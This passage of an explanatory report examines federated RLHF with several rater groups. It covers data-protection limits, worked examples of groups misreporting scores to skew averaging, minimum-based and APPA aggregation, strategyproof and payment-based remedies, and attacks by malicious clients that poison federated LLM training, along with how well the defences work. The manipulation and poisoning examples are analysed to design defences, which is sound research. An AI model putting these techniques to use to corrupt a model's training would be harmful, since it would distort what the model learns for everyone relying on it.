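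A client that records its members' religion is processing special-category data even if the records never leave its computer. Jiang and colleagues therefore go too far in calling federated training with privacy protections "architecturally compliant", though they also say that compliance depends on the details. One exception to the restrictions on special-category data allows non-profit bodies with a political, religious or trade-union aim to process data about their own members, provided they don't disclose it outside the body without consent. This might help a church or a political party run a client, but it wouldn't help a polling company.

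Truly anonymous statistics fall outside the regulation. The shares from a survey of 1,000 people would normally count as anonymous, but those from a group of three probably would not.

### How a group can gain by lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a method strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. It gives simple examples in which neither averaging nor MaxMin-RLHF is strategyproof. The examples concern individual raters but work equally well for groups. For example, group 1 might value answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 0.75.

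| Rule | Group 2's rewards | Honest result | Result if group 1 reports 0 for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | A 0.5, B 0 | A wins, 0.50 to 0.375 | B wins, 0.375 to 0.25 |
| Minimum | A 0.5, B 0.375 | A wins, 0.50 to 0.375 | B wins, 0.375 to 0 |

Bounding the scores between 0 and 1 does not prevent the lie, because all these scores are already in that range. But if the server averages the scores of N groups, the bound means one group can shift the comparison between two answers by at most 2/N, or 0.25 for eight groups. That is still a large shift when the honest averages differ by a few hundredths. If every group exaggerates as much as it can, the average becomes a majority vote and no longer reflects how much each group cares.

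Under the minimum rule, a bound barely helps, because any group can veto any answer by scoring it 0. In an example from Park and colleagues, one person prefers the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, and everyone else prefers the second by 80% to 20%. The minimum rule takes the lowest share for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 33% and 67%. By claiming a split of about 87% to 13%, the first person can make the result exactly 60% and 40%, their true preference, however many people are on the other side.

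A group can raise its weight under APPA by consistently underreporting its scores, because APPA gives more weight to groups with low past scores. Suppose eight groups each have an average score of 0.8, and one starts subtracting 0.4 from every score. Under plain averaging, this would not change which answer wins. Under APPA, the group's historical average falls towards 0.4, and its weight rises from 12.5% to 89%. The differences between its scores are unchanged, so it now largely decides which answers the policy learns. The false scores also lower the Fairness Index to about 0.97, below the 0.99 threshold, so the server keeps using the adaptive weights.

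### Lies that a formula limits

In these examples, a group can report any score it likes. If clients must instead score answers by a formula, the server can test the scores for consistency. With the Wasserstein reward on a two-option question, the scores for "1.00, 0.00" and "0.00, 1.00" must add up to 1, and two answers whose shares differ by 0.1 can't have scores that differ by more than 0.1. A group fails the first test if it subtracts 0.4 from every score, and the second if it gives 1 to one answer and 0 to a similar one.

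The group can still lie about its shares. Suppose 20%, 30% and 60% of three groups choose option 1, and the third group claims 100%. If training finds the best answer under each rule, the policy's share for option 1 ends up here:

| Rule | All groups honest | Third group claims 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 30% | 30% |
| Minimum | 40% | 60% |
| APPA | about 35% | about 57% |

Averaging Wasserstein rewards leads to the median, which doesn't move when the highest number gets higher, so the third group gains nothing under the average rule. It gets exactly what it wants under the minimum rule and comes close under APPA. In this example, a dishonest group can exploit only the two rules meant to protect badly served groups.

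The result for averaging depends on the Wasserstein reward. With the Jensen–Shannon reward, which *APPA* uses for countries, a group that exaggerates would pull the compromise towards itself. The consistency tests also need a formula, which ratings of ordinary chatbot answers would not have.

### Methods that make honesty the best choice

Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a median. They estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, take the median for each feature, and train the policy on a cautious version of the result. A rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. It does not reach zero, because errors in the estimates can change a median.

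The proof assumes that rewards are linear and that a policy can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers shorter without making them less detailed. Such independence is rare in real text. Part of the gap from the best average reward also shrinks only with more raters, so the guarantee is weak with only eight groups. A median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. If five groups value brevity at +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −1 and −1, the median is +0.1, which favours short answers, although the average is −0.34.

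Without such assumptions, removing the incentive to misreport can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward for k raters. Suppose each of eight groups has its own favourite answer, worth 1 to that group and almost nothing to the others, and all eight share a second choice worth nearly 1. The shared choice has a total value of almost 8. But a theorem on voting implies that a strategyproof method must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Following one group gives a total of about 1. The loss would be smaller in many real disagreements.

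Payments offer another way out. Park and colleagues charge each participant for the harm that its report causes the others:

cᵢ = Σⱼ d(Pⱼ, P̄) − min over p of Σⱼ d(Pⱼ, p)

The sums cover everyone except participant i. Pⱼ is participant j's reported opinion, d measures distance, and P̄ is the combined opinion that minimises the total distance to all reports. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then the best strategy, whatever the others do. They also show how to choose d so that P̄ matches their own family of rules.

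For example, let d be the squared difference, and let three groups prefer shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Third group's report | Combined share | Its distance from the result | Its charge | Total cost to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Lying brings the result closer to what the third group wants, but the charge more than cancels the gain. Even when everyone is honest, the third group pays 0.036 and each of the others pays 0.009, so the scheme charges a minority most for having unusual opinions. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as taxes or that a company could adjust what it pays people for feedback. If a group has no organisation, as with men, nobody could pay on its behalf. Charges also won't stop someone who only wants to ruin the model.

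### Sabotage and honest dissent

Work on corrupted clients makes no assumption about what a dishonest client wants. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) studies federated Q-learning, in which clients jointly estimate the value of each action in each situation. In one attack, corrupted clients reported −1,000,000 for everything. With plain averaging, the error grew by several orders of magnitude, while a robust estimator kept training stable. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 rules out this attack, but not the paper's subtler one, in which corrupted clients collude and all report one standard deviation above the honest average.

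Standard defences have done less well with language models. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with ten clients, three of them malicious. On one mix of data, the rule-based safety score was 51.7 with FedAvg, 60.2 with Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that resemble one another, and 51.5 with a trimmed mean, which drops extreme values. On another mix, FedAvg scored 49.4 and both defences scored lower, at 46.0 and 47.5. One likely reason is that the server drew only three clients per round. These defences rely on an honest majority, but at least two of the three clients would be malicious in about 18% of rounds. Having every group take part in every round would avoid this problem.

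The theory mostly covers small amounts of corruption. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an attacker controls a fraction c of the preference data, and notes that earlier methods limit the resulting loss to a multiple of √c. If c is 1%, √c is 0.1. If one of eight groups with equal shares of the data is dishonest, c is 12.5% and √c is about 0.35, so the guarantee is much weaker.

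Misreporting is hard to detect because honest groups also differ from one another. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. The updates from these two clients could look the same to the server, and Jiang and colleagues know of no method that can tell them apart. They suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, or excluding clients whose preferences are too far from a shared starting point. Either method could exclude the honest group with the most unusual preferences.

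Robust methods conflict with worst-group rules. If five groups score an answer 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, a trimmed mean discards the 0.1, while the minimum rule uses only that score. A server can't use both unless it has some other way to check whether the group reported the low score honestly.

An independent survey of the group could reveal large misreports. A random sample of 1,000 members has a 3-point margin of error, so it would easily detect a group claiming that 100% of its members prefer an answer when only 60% do, but not a group that adds two points to every share. However, someone outside the group would have to collect some of its members' preferences, which federation was supposed to make unnecessary.
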